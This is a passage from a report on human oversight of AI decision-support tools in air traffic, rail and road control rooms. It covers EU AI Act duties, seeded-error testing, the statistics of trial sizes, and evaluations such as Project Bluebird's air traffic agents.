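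Some of those closing articles amend the sector laws so that new aviation and rail rules on AI safety components must take Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act into account. That section contains the design requirements, including Article 14, so future sector rules should reflect them. The Act does not require the same for the deployer's duties in Article 26, which is in the next section.

The EU's rail interoperability directive excludes metros and trams, and the Commission's draft limits the road entry to road authorities and operators of intelligent transport systems, so a tool that holds buses or metro trains seems to fall outside both. A bus company should still check whether its tool is covered, because the Commission's road examples include a translation tool for public transport control centres and their drivers.

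| Tool | Place in the Act | Do Articles 14 and 26 apply directly? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that adjusts traffic lights for a critical road authority | Annex III | Yes, on the draft reading | 2 December 2027 |
| Traffic analysis that triggers no changes | Outside the high-risk class | No | None |
| AI safety component of a cable car, if it meets both product conditions | Annex I, Section A | Yes, though later rules may limit some duties | 2 August 2028 |
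| AI safety component in aviation or main-line rail | Annex I, Section B | No | Classification rule from 2 August 2028; oversight rules depend on the sector |
| Tool that holds buses or metro trains | Probably outside the high-risk class | Probably not | None |

Article 14 does not start to bind railways on 2 August 2028. A public road authority has until 2 August 2030 to comply for a high-risk tool that is in service before December 2027, provided the tool's design does not change significantly.

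Organisations whose tools are outside the high-risk class still have one AI-specific duty. Article 4 requires them to support their staff's AI literacy. Since July 2026, it has stated that they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

### Aviation rules in Europe and the United States

EASA's 2024 concept paper, which sorts tools by their authority, also sets human-factors objectives. A tool should explain its output when the user can make use of the explanation, and in a way that helps her judge the output. Where the user and the tool work as a team, the design should help them share an understanding of the situation. Other objectives cover how they communicate, how the design limits and tolerates user errors, and how the tool helps the user when it fails.

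These objectives are not yet law. EASA undertakes in its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, to respond to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. It published its first proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the proposal covers human factors, AI assurance and ethics, and was open for comment for three months.

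That proposal is a general framework. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to write the framework into the rules for each area of aviation. It had not appeared in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* by the end of May 2026, and in late July an aerodrome proposal from April was still at the top of EASA's consultation list. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show the rulemaking in a phase that runs until 2027, with a third issue of the concept paper still to come.

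European air traffic organisations have a general duty to assess the safety of changes to their systems, which include people and procedures as well as equipment. An assessment of a conflict-resolution tool should therefore cover what happens when a controller accepts a suggested turn that sends an aircraft towards a third one.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and runs the country's air traffic control. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles for introducing AI within existing safety requirements. It warns against treating AI as a person and separates human responsibilities from the requirements a tool must meet. The roadmap is a plan and creates no binding oversight duty like those in Articles 14 and 26.

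### Rail rules in the EU and Britain

EU railways must follow a common method for assessing risk. When a company plans a safety-significant change, it has to identify the hazards, show how it will control them and have an independent body check the assessment. The method covers changes to operations and organisation as well as technology. Britain kept a version of it after leaving the EU. The Office of Rail and Road, the British regulator, also enforces regulations from 2006 that require railway companies to have a safety management system.

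These are general duties, with no equivalent of Article 14's provision on automation bias, and Britain has no counterpart to the AI Act. A good hazard assessment would still cover what happens when a signaller accepts wrong advice. But if the interlocking would prevent a collision, the company may decide that a new dispatching tool is not a significant change for safety. No independent body then has to examine whether dispatchers can catch the tool's errors, even if those errors delay thousands of passengers.

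### Whether oversight duties only shift the blame

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) reviews 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them. It also argues that the policies make faulty tools look acceptable, because an agency can answer any objection by pointing to the person in charge. That person is also easy to blame when something goes wrong.

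Green wrote about government algorithms in fields such as criminal justice, and his evidence does not come from control rooms. His first point still fits the flow management experiment, where no policy would have given the busy volunteers more time to check.

More accurate tools can make oversight harder. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, argues that accuracy creates trust, and that people who trust automation more are less likely to detect its failures. If a tool makes 50 recommendations a shift and one in 1,000 is wrong, an operator encounters an error about once in 20 shifts. The post goes too far in claiming that Article 14 does not acknowledge such problems, since the article mentions automation bias. But the article requires only that people be able to remain aware of that bias.

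Operators can be held personally liable for errors at work. British health and safety law requires employees to take reasonable care for others affected by their work, in addition to the employer's own duties. After the Bad Aibling collision, a German court convicted the dispatcher of negligent homicide and sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. He had been playing a game on his phone, and no decision support tool had advised him. The case therefore gives little guidance on how a court would treat an operator who accepted a tool's wrong recommendation.

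Other rules protect operators or place some responsibility on suppliers. EU law on reporting aviation incidents promotes a "just culture", in which staff do not face punishment for actions in keeping with their experience and training, except in cases of gross negligence. The EU's revised product liability directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, can make a supplier liable for injuries caused by defective software.

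The main reply to Green is that oversight can work if an organisation specifies what operators need, such as time and independent information, and then tests whether they catch errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares two ways to test oversight, checklists and experiments with real users. Checklists take little effort but may miss ineffective oversight, while experiments take more effort and must be adapted to each setting.

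Green's own proposal is close to this reply, because he would make agencies produce evidence that oversight works before they adopt a tool. But the objection still holds if an organisation can record that its operators miss most errors and put the tool into service anyway. The word "effectively" in Article 14 gives a regulator grounds to challenge that decision, but without a pass mark the regulator and the organisation could argue about how many missed errors are too many.

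### A file of evidence for a road incident tool

Suppose a road authority buys a machine-learning tool that detects crashes on camera and recommends lane closures and diversions. An operator approves each plan before any sign changes. The authority has to decide whether the tool is high-risk, and then show that its operators can oversee it.

"The operator makes the decision" is not enough to settle the first point. The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from a professional association for privacy and AI governance, recommends an approved note explaining why a system is or is not high-risk. It adds that an organisation chart does not prove oversight. The road authority's file could contain the following:

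| Item | Contents | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Classification note | What the tool changes by itself, what happens if it misses a crash, whether the authority is a critical entity, and who decided | Article 6 |
| Known limits | Detection rates by day, at night and in fog; stretches of road without cameras | Article 14(4)(a) and (c) |
| People | Overseers on each shift, their training, and written authority to reject a plan without asking a supervisor | Article 26(2) |
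| Time | How long a check takes on quiet and busy shifts, compared with the time available | Article 14(1) |
| Reliance | In simulation, how many wrong plans operators accepted and how many missed crashes they found | Article 14(4)(b) |
| Rejecting and stopping | Timed trials of both, and what the signs display once the tool is off | Article 14(4)(d) and (e) |
| Data | Camera failures, and the dates of the last updates to maps and diversion plans | Article 26(4) |
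| Logs and faults | Recommendations and responses, who can suspend the tool at night, and whom to inform | Article 26(5) and (6) |

The legal minimum of six months for keeping logs is short. If the tool misses a serious crash about once a year, six months of logs probably won't include any of these misses.

The timing trials could change the design. At 100 kilometres an hour, a driver two kilometres from a blocked lane reaches it in 72 seconds. If the operator needs 40 seconds to check the camera and the signs take 20 to change, she has 12 seconds to notice the alert. A phone call could easily occupy her for longer than that. If the file lists her as the safeguard for that driver, it makes her responsible for a warning she often cannot give in time.

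The authority could instead let the tool display "caution" at once and leave the lane closure and diversion to the operator. This would protect drivers better, and a false alarm would do little harm. But the tool would then act on traffic by itself to prevent accidents, which would make it more like the traffic-light software in the Commission's draft and so more likely to count as high-risk. An authority that kept the tool purely advisory to avoid the paperwork would leave its operator with those 12 seconds.

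## Testing whether an operator can oversee the tool

The road operator with 12 seconds to notice an alert cannot protect the driver two kilometres from the blocked lane, even if she has the skill to judge a diversion plan and written authority to reject it. *Meaningful oversight* means that the person can detect a wrong output and change the outcome in time, so an organisation that claims to have it should be able to demonstrate both. The law sets no pass mark, so the organisation has to choose one, preferably before it sees any results.

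### Conditions that can fail

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions, drawing on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science:

- *Causal power:* the overseer has an action available that would prevent the harm.
- *Epistemic access:* she knows enough about the situation to see that she must act, and how.
- *Self-control:* she can choose that action and carry it out, which includes being able to keep her attention on the work.
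- *Fitting intentions:* she wants to prevent the harm.

In their account, oversight is effective only if all four conditions hold. A signaller who has perfect information but cannot stop a route therefore does not provide effective oversight.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off their list of conditions because they see it as helping a person meet the others. A test should still separate competence from information. If an experienced signaller notices an error and a recruit with the same screen does not, the recruit needs training. If neither notices, the screen probably lacks information they need. Time should also be listed separately, because control room operators so often run out of it.

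| Condition | Term in Sterz and colleagues | How it can fail | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Epistemic access | The driver's call about a faulty door goes to another desk | Check that the operator's real sources reveal the error |
| Competence | Epistemic access | A recruit cannot tell a poor train order from a good one | Show recorded cases with no time limit and ask which advice is wrong |
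| Time and attention | Self-control and epistemic access | Advice arrives faster than she can check it, or after three dull hours | Time her checks at peak load and late in a quiet shift |
| Authority and means | Causal power | She cancels a diversion after drivers have left the motorway | Time the interval from her decision to a change in the traffic |
| Motivation | Fitting intentions | Each rejection means writing a report | Compare rejections with and without the report |

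The test of competence costs little because it needs only recorded cases and a quiet room. If operators cannot find the tool's errors with unlimited time, there is no need to test in a simulator whether they can find them in a minute.

Testing the means of intervention can expose what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", which seem to give the overseer influence but make no difference, such as a stop button that does not work. British signallers can block Automatic Route Setting (ARS) by placing reminders, but a reminder placed a second too late gives the signaller no more influence than a broken stop button. A demonstration in a quiet training room would not reveal this problem.

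Motivation is harder to test. Sterz and colleagues warn of a role conflict when the overseer also uses the system to make her own decisions. Their example is a personnel manager who must both pick the best candidates and watch for unfairness. This double role is normal in a control room. A dispatcher whose managers judge her on punctuality uses the tool to reduce delay and is also supposed to question it. Giving the oversight to somebody else would rarely leave enough time to act.

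Sterz and colleagues write that an operator may let a wrong output stand if she has to file a report on each override and doubts she could justify this one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 study based on co-design workshops, adds that satisfying work makes suitable intentions more likely. A simulator is a poor place to measure any of this, because people tend to try harder when they know they are being watched. Better evidence would be how the organisation treated the last operator who overruled the tool and turned out to be wrong.

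### The time budget

Suppose an operator needs 45 seconds to check a recommendation properly. At 60 recommendations an hour, checking takes 45 minutes, or 75 per cent of her time. With no other work, she could check at most 80 an hour, so she would fall behind at 90. If radio calls and coordination take 20 minutes of each hour, she can check only 53, and even 60 recommendations are too many.

Recommendations also arrive unevenly. If they come at random, at an average of 60 an hour, some will arrive while she is still checking an earlier one. The standard formula for a single queue gives the average wait before she can start:

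wait = *b* × *s* ÷ (2 × (1 − *b*))

Here *s* is the time per check and *b* is the share of her time spent checking. If *s* is 45 seconds and *b* is 0.75, the average wait is 67.5 seconds, so she finishes a check nearly two minutes after the recommendation appears. By then, two jets four minutes apart would have used up almost half of their margin. At 40 recommendations an hour, the average wait falls to 22.5 seconds. Even if all the checks fit within the hour, recommendations can therefore expire before she looks at them.

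Chen, Ren and colleagues, in *Conflict Detection and Resolution Considering Human–Machine and Air–Ground Interaction*, simulated how the time a controller needs affects an optimising tool that recommends detours around other aircraft. No people took part. Each detour needed two radio instructions, one to turn away and one to turn back. The software reserved 2.76 seconds for the controller's decision and 17.74 seconds for each radio exchange, or about 38 seconds per detour, and assumed the controller could do only one thing at a time.

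The tool resolved every conflict at 60 flights an hour, but at 160 its success rate was up to 24.3 per cent lower than that of a version that ignored the time a controller takes to act. A supplier who tests a tool as if controllers acted instantly may therefore overstate what it can do in heavy traffic.

The time allowed for the controller's decision looks too short for oversight. Chen and colleagues took it from a 2010 paper on controllers' reaction times, but checking a recommended turn against every other aircraft takes longer than reacting to it. If a check took 20 seconds, the time reserved for each detour would rise from 38 seconds to 55, and the number of detours that fit into an hour would fall from 94 to 65. Evaluators should time real checks with the tool in question and plan for slow checks as well as average ones.

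### Running a seeded-error trial

A *seeded error* is a wrong recommendation that testers insert into a simulation to see whether the operator catches it. The steps below use a hypothetical tool that recommends turns to en-route controllers.

1. **Define the harmful errors.** A turn towards a third aircraft is one, and a conflict that the tool fails to flag is another. A turn that adds a minute of flying is wrong but does not belong in this test. For each harmful error, work out the last moment at which a new instruction would still keep the aircraft five miles apart.
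2. **Build realistic scenarios.** Start from recorded traffic and include the pilot requests, telephone calls and handovers that compete for the controller's attention.
3. **Seed errors that the tool could really make.** Earlier tests of the tool are the best source. Otherwise, give it an old position report or an unfamiliar airspace restriction and see what it recommends. An absurd turn that anybody would notice tests nothing.
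4. **Run qualified operators at normal and peak load.** Include recent recruits as well as volunteers with twenty years' experience. Some errors should come late in a quiet run, and others just after a disruption, when workload rises sharply for somebody who has mostly been watching.
5. **Score detection, correction and time separately.** Count sound recommendations that controllers reject too, because somebody who rejects everything will catch every seeded error.
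6. **Decide,** using limits set before the trial.

The fifth step often explains a failure. In these invented results, controllers faced 50 seeded errors at each level of traffic:

| | Normal load | Peak load |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the error | 48 | 44 |
| Chose a safe alternative | 47 | 41 |
| Gave the instruction in time | 46 | 33 |

At peak load, controllers noticed 88 per cent of the errors but prevented only 66 per cent of the harm. More training in spotting errors could prevent at most six of the 17 failures. In eight of them, the controller had a safe solution but ran out of time, so earlier advice or less traffic would help more.

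A controller may also avoid the harm without noticing the error, by following a plan she already had. That is a good outcome, but testers should record it separately because the error could have caused harm without the plan.

The scenario should also include other people's work. Europe's Rail's *D32.4* (2026) describes a Dutch simulation in which people in several roles worked with automatic train operation, where software drives the train. Workload rose for traffic and network controllers because the information from the automated trains did not fit their existing traffic management system and procedures. A trial of one operator with one new tool could miss such a problem.

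### How many trials are enough

Suppose 30 controllers each face one seeded error and all of them catch it. The result sounds conclusive, but if controllers really missed 5 per cent of such errors, there would still be a 21 per cent chance of 30 catches in a row (0.95³⁰). The highest miss rate compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of *p* that solves

(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05

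The limit is 9.5 per cent, or about 10. When there are no misses, testers can estimate it by dividing three by the number of trials. To bring the limit down to 1 per cent, they need about 300 trials without a miss. One miss in 300 raises it to about 1.6 per cent, and they would then need 473 trials in total, with no further misses, to bring it back to 1 per cent.

Demanding a perfect score would also fail good operators. Controllers who miss one error in 200, half the rate that a 1 per cent standard allows, have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a miss. A longer test that allows a few misses is fairer. The testers should fix the number of trials and the number of misses allowed in advance, because anybody who keeps adding trials until the result looks good will eventually pass a bad tool.

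Whether a 10 per cent miss rate is good enough depends on how often the tool makes harmful errors. Suppose a control centre receives 1,000 recommendations a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous, which means one dangerous recommendation every ten days. If controllers miss 10 per cent of them, one gets through about every 100 days. If they miss 1 per cent, one gets through about every 1,000 days, or a little under three years. A centre with another reliable barrier against collision might accept a 1 per cent miss rate, but it would be very unlikely to accept 10 per cent.

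The calculation of an upper limit on the miss rate assumes that trials are independent, which repeated trials by the same person are not. Suppose one controller in ten never looks beyond the two aircraft in conflict, and so always misses a turn that would send one of them towards a third, while the other controllers never miss one. The true miss rate is 10 per cent. If three controllers do 100 trials each, there is a 73 per cent chance that none of them has this habit. The testers would then see no misses in 300 trials and report an upper limit of 1 per cent. With 30 controllers doing ten trials each, the chance that none has the habit falls to 4 per cent.

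A common adjustment divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of trials per person and *r* is the correlation between results from the same person. If *r* is 0.2, 300 trials spread over 30 controllers count as about 107 independent trials, and the upper limit is 2.8 per cent. If three controllers do the 300 trials, they count as about 14, and the limit is 19 per cent. Testers cannot estimate *r* from a test with no misses, so they have to take a value from earlier work or assume a cautious one.

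The same reasoning applies to the errors. If every controller sees the same third aircraft in the same place, the trial mostly measures how visible that aircraft is, so testers should vary the traffic, the position of the error and its cause.

### Why a test makes operators more alert

A tool that makes one error in 1,000 recommendations, at 60 an hour, produces an error about every 17 hours. Running a simulator long enough to test at that rate would be too expensive, so testers might insert six errors an hour, which makes errors 100 times as common as in service. After seeing two errors, a sensible controller will start looking for more, and may check the tool more closely than they would in service.

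After months of sound advice from the tool in service, an operator tends to check it less, which Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". A two-hour simulator session in which the tool makes many mistakes will not reproduce that carelessness and may temporarily reduce it.

A trial with frequent errors is still useful if evaluators treat failure as stronger evidence than success. Controllers in such a trial expect errors, so they have close to the best chance they will ever have of catching them. If they still miss a quarter of the errors, they are unlikely to do better in routine work. If they catch them all, the trial has shown that they have enough information, competence and time to do so, but not that they will still catch errors after six uneventful months.

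Testers can give each controller hours of sound advice from the tool before a single error appears, and analyse only that error. At one error per two-hour session, 300 trials would take 600 hours, compared with 50 hours at six errors an hour. They would also require 300 controllers, because each controller can encounter a first error only once. Earlier participants must not tell later ones about the error.

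Few control centres have that many people to spare. With 30 controllers and no misses, the limit is again about 10 per cent. Most organisations therefore have no practical way to test a safety case's claim that the operator catches 99 per cent of rare errors. It would be more prudent to assume that the operator misses 10 per cent and design the rest of the system accordingly.

### AI4REALNET's evaluation framework

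AI4REALNET, the European project on power grids, railways and air traffic, has designed an evaluation that covers much more than oversight. The evaluation has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, according to the progress report for October 2024 to September 2025 in CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*. The project runs its tools in simulated networks, where separate software agents imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures, and measures how well performance recovers. Other protocols assess operators' workload, trust and experience of using the tools. The project plans two validation campaigns, according to its *Evaluation and test protocols*.

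The progress report gives no results from signallers or air traffic controllers. The only user evaluation among the project's publications listed on CORDIS is of a tool for power grids. Transport results may still come, because the project runs until 31 March 2027, according to the AI-on-Demand Platform's *AI4REALNET* page.

The simulated failures could be a good source of seeded errors. If an agent corrupts a train's reported position, the project can measure how much delay the tool's next recommendation causes. With a signaller at the screen, the project could also record whether she noticed the error and whether she changed the route in time. A tool that recovers well from the corrupted data might still give her no sign that the data was wrong.

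The framework's 62 indicators also need to be ranked by importance. A tool could score well on 61 of them and fail on the one that counts how many dangerous recommendations operators accept. An organisation that borrows the framework should decide which indicators a tool must pass to be used.

The US Federal Railroad Administration paid for ABOARD, a framework for testing railway AI with a person in the loop. That contract has ended, and further software depends on new funding, according to Progressive Railroading's *How one RD firm aims to make human AI systems testing*.

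### Project Bluebird's exam for AI agents

Project Bluebird gives software an existing exam for people. It is a partnership between NATS, Britain's main air traffic service, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Its researchers have built a *digital twin*, a simulation of the airspace above and around London that they keep realistic with operational data. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) reports that the twin draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. The twin varies how aircraft climb, descend and respond, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a single version of events.

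Controllers can watch an agent work in the twin, inspect its plans if it supplies them, take over individual aircraft and replay what happened. Pepper and colleagues consider this necessary because automated tests alone do not capture how a trained controller judges a situation.

NATS trainees take a five-month basic course that includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. For *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), Carvell, Thomas and colleagues recreated the exercises in the twin and hid the exam exercises from the agents. Each agent then controlled traffic in three half-hour exams. An instructor watched each exam and wrote a report, and a certified assessor used the reports to grade four areas of competence. A trainee must be satisfactory in all four to pass.

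The researchers tested two agents. Hawk follows rules drawn from expert interviews and training materials. Falcon is an optimiser that plans routes for all the aircraft together.

| Area | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
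| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Neither agent let two aircraft get too close, but both failed on safety because the course also requires instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if the controller gave no more. For example, trainees learn to clear a climbing aircraft only to a level 1,000 feet below the traffic above it. Hawk's assessor found six failures to ensure separation in this way and one unsafe instruction.

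This standard also matters for oversight. If an agent clears an aircraft to a safe level, a supervisor can safely look away for a minute. If the agent instead clears it through another aircraft's level and relies on a turn two minutes later, the supervisor has only those two minutes to notice that the turn hasn't happened. Neither agent passed the area that would give a human supervisor the most time to notice a problem.

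Judging technique also partly avoids the sample-size problem. Three exams without a loss of separation are compatible with a loss in as many as 63 per cent of exams, so the count alone is weak evidence. An instructor who sees an agent repeatedly rely on a later instruction can spot this weakness before it causes a loss. Evaluators could assess supervisors the same way, by recording whether a controller looked for a third aircraft as well as whether she caught the error.

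Expert grades vary, however. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between their scores was 0.59, where 1 would mean they ranked the runs identically. That is far better than chance, and the instructors were as consistent in grading agents as in grading trainees, but their disagreement is a reason not to let a single instructor decide. The exam process adds a separate assessor.

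In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by the industry body CANSO, Richard Cannon of NATS says that in the first tests the team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. The agent then struggled with long-term planning. Cannon blames processing power rather than the agent's method. He may be right, but a controller would have to supervise the version that runs in real time.

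The twin itself needs evidence that it is accurate enough. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) describe that evidence in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, but say they do not yet claim to have it. According to Aerospace America, Bluebird also planned a 2026 experiment in which an agent would receive live traffic data. The twin was first used in live recruitment in autumn 2025, when NATS tested trainee candidates on a platform based on it (NATS, 2026).

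### Why a competent agent can be hard to supervise

If Hawk improves enough to pass the whole course, that will show it can control traffic in Medway, but not that a person can supervise it. Carvell and colleagues left human factors out of the agents' exam and plan to address them later. Nobody in the exam had to catch an agent's mistake before it took effect.

A more accurate tool can result in more harmful errors getting past controllers. Suppose one tool makes a harmful error in every 100 recommendations, and controllers catch 95 per cent of them because they are used to checking. Five errors in 10,000 recommendations get through. A second tool makes a harmful error in only one of every 1,000 recommendations, but its errors are subtle and its controllers have relaxed, so they catch 40 per cent. Six errors in 10,000 recommendations get through. Any test of the tools alone would favour the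 second, because it makes a tenth as many harmful errors.

Bluebird's own agents show that a more competent agent can be harder to supervise. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers thought aloud while watching Hawk and Falcon at work. For each aircraft, the display marked the other aircraft that the agent treated as relevant, and Falcon's display also showed its complete plans. The controllers saw the benefit of having the plans but found Falcon harder to interpret, although in January 2025 it had passed one more area of the exam than Hawk.

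The display did help the controllers diagnose poor choices. In one case, Hawk treated an aircraft as relevant because another was catching up with it, and the controllers pointed out that the second aircraft was only 12 knots faster. At that rate the gap shrinks by one nautical mile every five minutes. In another case, they could not understand why Hawk was still steering an aircraft that could have returned to its own navigation.

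These findings are preliminary, and Procter and colleagues do not say how many controllers took part or how many errors they missed. The controllers were watching in order to comment and had no traffic of their own, which is easier than supervising. The study suggests that controllers can see an agent's reasoning and still not trust it. They became more negative about an agent when they saw it repeat a mistake, and they judged it by the standards of good controlling as well as by its safety.

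Falcon may be particularly hard to oversee. Carvell and colleagues found that it tends to seek highly optimised paths, while trainees learn orderly, repeatable techniques. A supervisor who knows what a competent colleague would do next can notice when the colleague does something else. If an agent's good decisions also look unusual, an unexpected move no longer helps her spot a mistake.

### Pass, restrict or reject

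Before the trial, the organisation should write down which results would lead to each decision. For the tool that recommends turns, the criteria could look like this:

| Decision | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Pass | At peak load, the upper limit for missed harmful errors is below the agreed maximum. Slow checks still fit into the available time. Controllers can reject advice and stop the tool before harm occurs. |
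| Restrict | Controllers meet the same standard in some conditions, such as conflicts between two isolated aircraft, and the organisation can reliably keep the tool within them. |
| Reject | Controllers cannot find the errors even without a time limit, or the harm comes too soon for any correction, and no other safeguard covers the gap. |

The first row uses the upper limit because the observed miss rate in a small trial can be lower than the true rate. If the agreed maximum is 1 per cent, 30 trials without a miss are too few to establish a pass or a failure. The organisation can run more trials, or use the tool only where a miss rate of 10 per cent would be tolerable.

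Sterz and colleagues suggest letting the overseer reduce how fast a system produces outputs. If each check takes 45 seconds, cutting recommendations from 90 to 40 an hour reduces the checking time from more than an hour to 30 minutes. But the air traffic doesn't slow down, so somebody still has to deal with the other 50 problems. If these are conflicts that controllers can resolve at a glance, leaving out the advice does little harm. Otherwise the supervisor has to split the sector or accept fewer flights.

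Another way to reduce the load is to have a person review only some outputs. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the software proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the software acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses. That probability may not hold in unfamiliar conditions, where the software could propose a single wrong answer and act on it without review.

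**Narrowing the tool's scope.** A railway could switch off a dispatching tool during engineering work if that is when dispatchers miss its errors. A limit works best when software can enforce it, as with "no recommendation if a third aircraft is within 20 miles of either flight", though testers still have to confirm that 20 miles is enough. A rule like "use only in simple traffic" leaves a controller to decide what is simple when she is busy and least able to think about it.

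**An independent safeguard**, run as a separate program, could calculate where each recommended turn leads and block any that would bring two aircraft within five miles of each other. Railway interlocking does a similar job for train routes. The safeguard should use different software from the tool and, where possible, different data, so that one wrong position report does not cause errors in both. The testers should therefore run the seeded errors through the safeguard as well.

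Each of these changes alters the operator's job, so she needs another trial. A controller who knows that a program blocks dangerous turns may stop looking for them. That could be acceptable if the program is good enough alone, but then the safety case should not count her as a safeguard against those turns, and her job description should not make her responsible for them.

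## Introducing the tool, training operators and monitoring its use

A simulator trial lasts a few days, but a tool may stay in a control room for decades, as Automatic Route Setting (ARS) has. In that time, traffic patterns change, suppliers update the software, and operators who remember working without the tool retire. An organisation therefore needs a plan for introducing the tool and a way to notice later if operators have stopped catching its mistakes.

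### Four stages, each with a condition for moving on

The table shows a cautious introduction for a hypothetical railway dispatching tool. In the second stage, *shadow operation*, the tool runs on live data, but its output does not affect traffic. Managers should write down the conditions before the first stage begins, because an announced launch date puts pressure on everyone to find the tool ready.

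| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Dispatchers and developers work through recorded disruptions together | For every fact the dispatchers used, the tool either receives it or shows that it lacks it |
| Shadow operation | The tool makes recommendations that nobody acts on | A panel finds few enough harmful recommendations in each kind of traffic the tool will handle |
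| Limited use | Trained dispatchers on one line can accept its recommendations | They catch enough deliberately inserted errors in a simulator, and checking fits into normal staffing |
| Wider use | Other control rooms adopt the tool one at a time | Each room meets the same conditions on its own traffic before the next one starts |

Dispatchers contribute most to the tool's design when they describe particular bad days rather than features they would like. The dispatcher who took the call about the express train's faulty door can point out that the tool has no way to receive that information. The design group should include a recent recruit and someone who dislikes the idea of the tool, because enthusiasts tolerate faults that their colleagues will not.

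**Shadow operation** measures how often the tool is wrong on real data, in which some position reports arrive late and some phone calls are never typed in. It can't measure how much dispatchers rely on the tool, because nobody has to decide whether to follow its advice. It also becomes less informative after the first disagreement. If the tool would have sent the express first and the dispatcher sends the local, every later recommendation responds to a situation that the tool's plan would not have produced. Evaluators then need a simulator to judge the plan as a whole.

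Dispatchers should not see the recommendations until they have acted, or the tool will influence the traffic. Reviewing them at the end of a shift does no harm and lets dispatchers start to learn where the tool goes wrong.

The shadow period also has to be long enough to include difficult conditions. If a certain kind of storm comes on one day in 50, a 50-day period has a 36 per cent chance of containing none (0.98⁵⁰), and a 90-day period has a 16 per cent chance.

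**Limited use** can sensibly start on a quiet branch line, where mistakes do less harm, and then extend to a busy line before going further. On the quiet line, a tool that makes five recommendations a day and is wrong one time in 100 will make a wrong one only about every 20 days, so staff would see few of its errors. Organisations also tend to give trials extra staff, as the transit agency did in the Chicago bus trials. A few weeks at normal staffing should follow, to find out whether dispatchers will have time to check the recommendations.

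Extending the tool to one control room at a time lets evaluators compare rooms that have it with rooms that don't, over the same weeks and in the same weather.

Different functions of the same tool may have to go through the stages at different speeds. Tennessee's evaluation of its Interstate 24 system gives some support for using the automatic speed limits more widely, but none for expanding diversion routing, which it left out. The project's goal of having operators modify or ignore few suggestions would be a poor condition for moving to the next stage, because operators could meet it by accepting suggestions without checking them.

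### How British controllers learn what a tool is good for

Other people influence how operators view a tool. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, studied how British air traffic controllers work with their existing tools. They observed two operations rooms and some simulator training, and held discussions of about an hour with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college.

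One controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts a warning tool flagged were never conflicts, and that the skill was in weeding those out. Another estimated that a tool was right 90 per cent of the time, and was careful in situations where it had misled them before. Procter and Rouncefield call this knowledge a tool's *trust contours*, the regions in which a controller has learned to trust it to a greater or lesser degree. It resembles what Lee and See call specificity, but controllers acquire it case by case.

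Operators also learn from each other how to use a tool. British controllers work in *watches*, groups that follow the same shift pattern for long periods. Members look at how their colleagues use a tool, ask why, and pass on tips. As a result, different watches use the same equipment in different ways.

A centre introducing a tool may do better to train whole watches in turn than to train a few volunteers from every watch, who would return to colleagues unable to compare experiences with them. Mistaken tips spread among operators as easily as sound ones, so evaluators should also report results for each watch. An average for the centre could hide a watch that has learned to dismiss a useful warning.

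In *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, a second paper from the same research programme, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) describe how trust between controllers also depends on the institution. Controllers use shortcuts and leave more unsaid with a colleague whose style they know well, but are more formal and make their intentions explicit with somebody new. They are still willing to work with the newcomer because they trust the training and assessment that qualified that person for the sector.

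When a tool is new, nobody on the watch has worked with it, and controllers may not know what it had to do to gain approval or who judged it. An employer can partly make up for this by showing controllers the results from each stage of the introduction, including the failures. It could also approve the tool for one sector at a time, as it does with controllers.

According to the 2026 paper, controllers who doubt a tool draw on their own and their colleagues' knowledge of the unusual cases in which it needs checking, use their understanding of how it works, and compare it with other tools. They are also trained never to base a decision on tools alone. If a recommendation appears with no second source on the screen, controllers lose one of these checks.

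Procter and Rouncefield conclude that a tool can be useful without being perfectly dependable, as long as controllers can recognise where it is weak. That is plausible, but the studies describe what controllers do and say, and did not measure how many errors controllers miss. Controllers may therefore know fewer of a tool's weaknesses than they think. The conclusion also depends on those weaknesses staying the same, and an update to a machine-learning tool can change them suddenly.

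### SMART's first ten weeks

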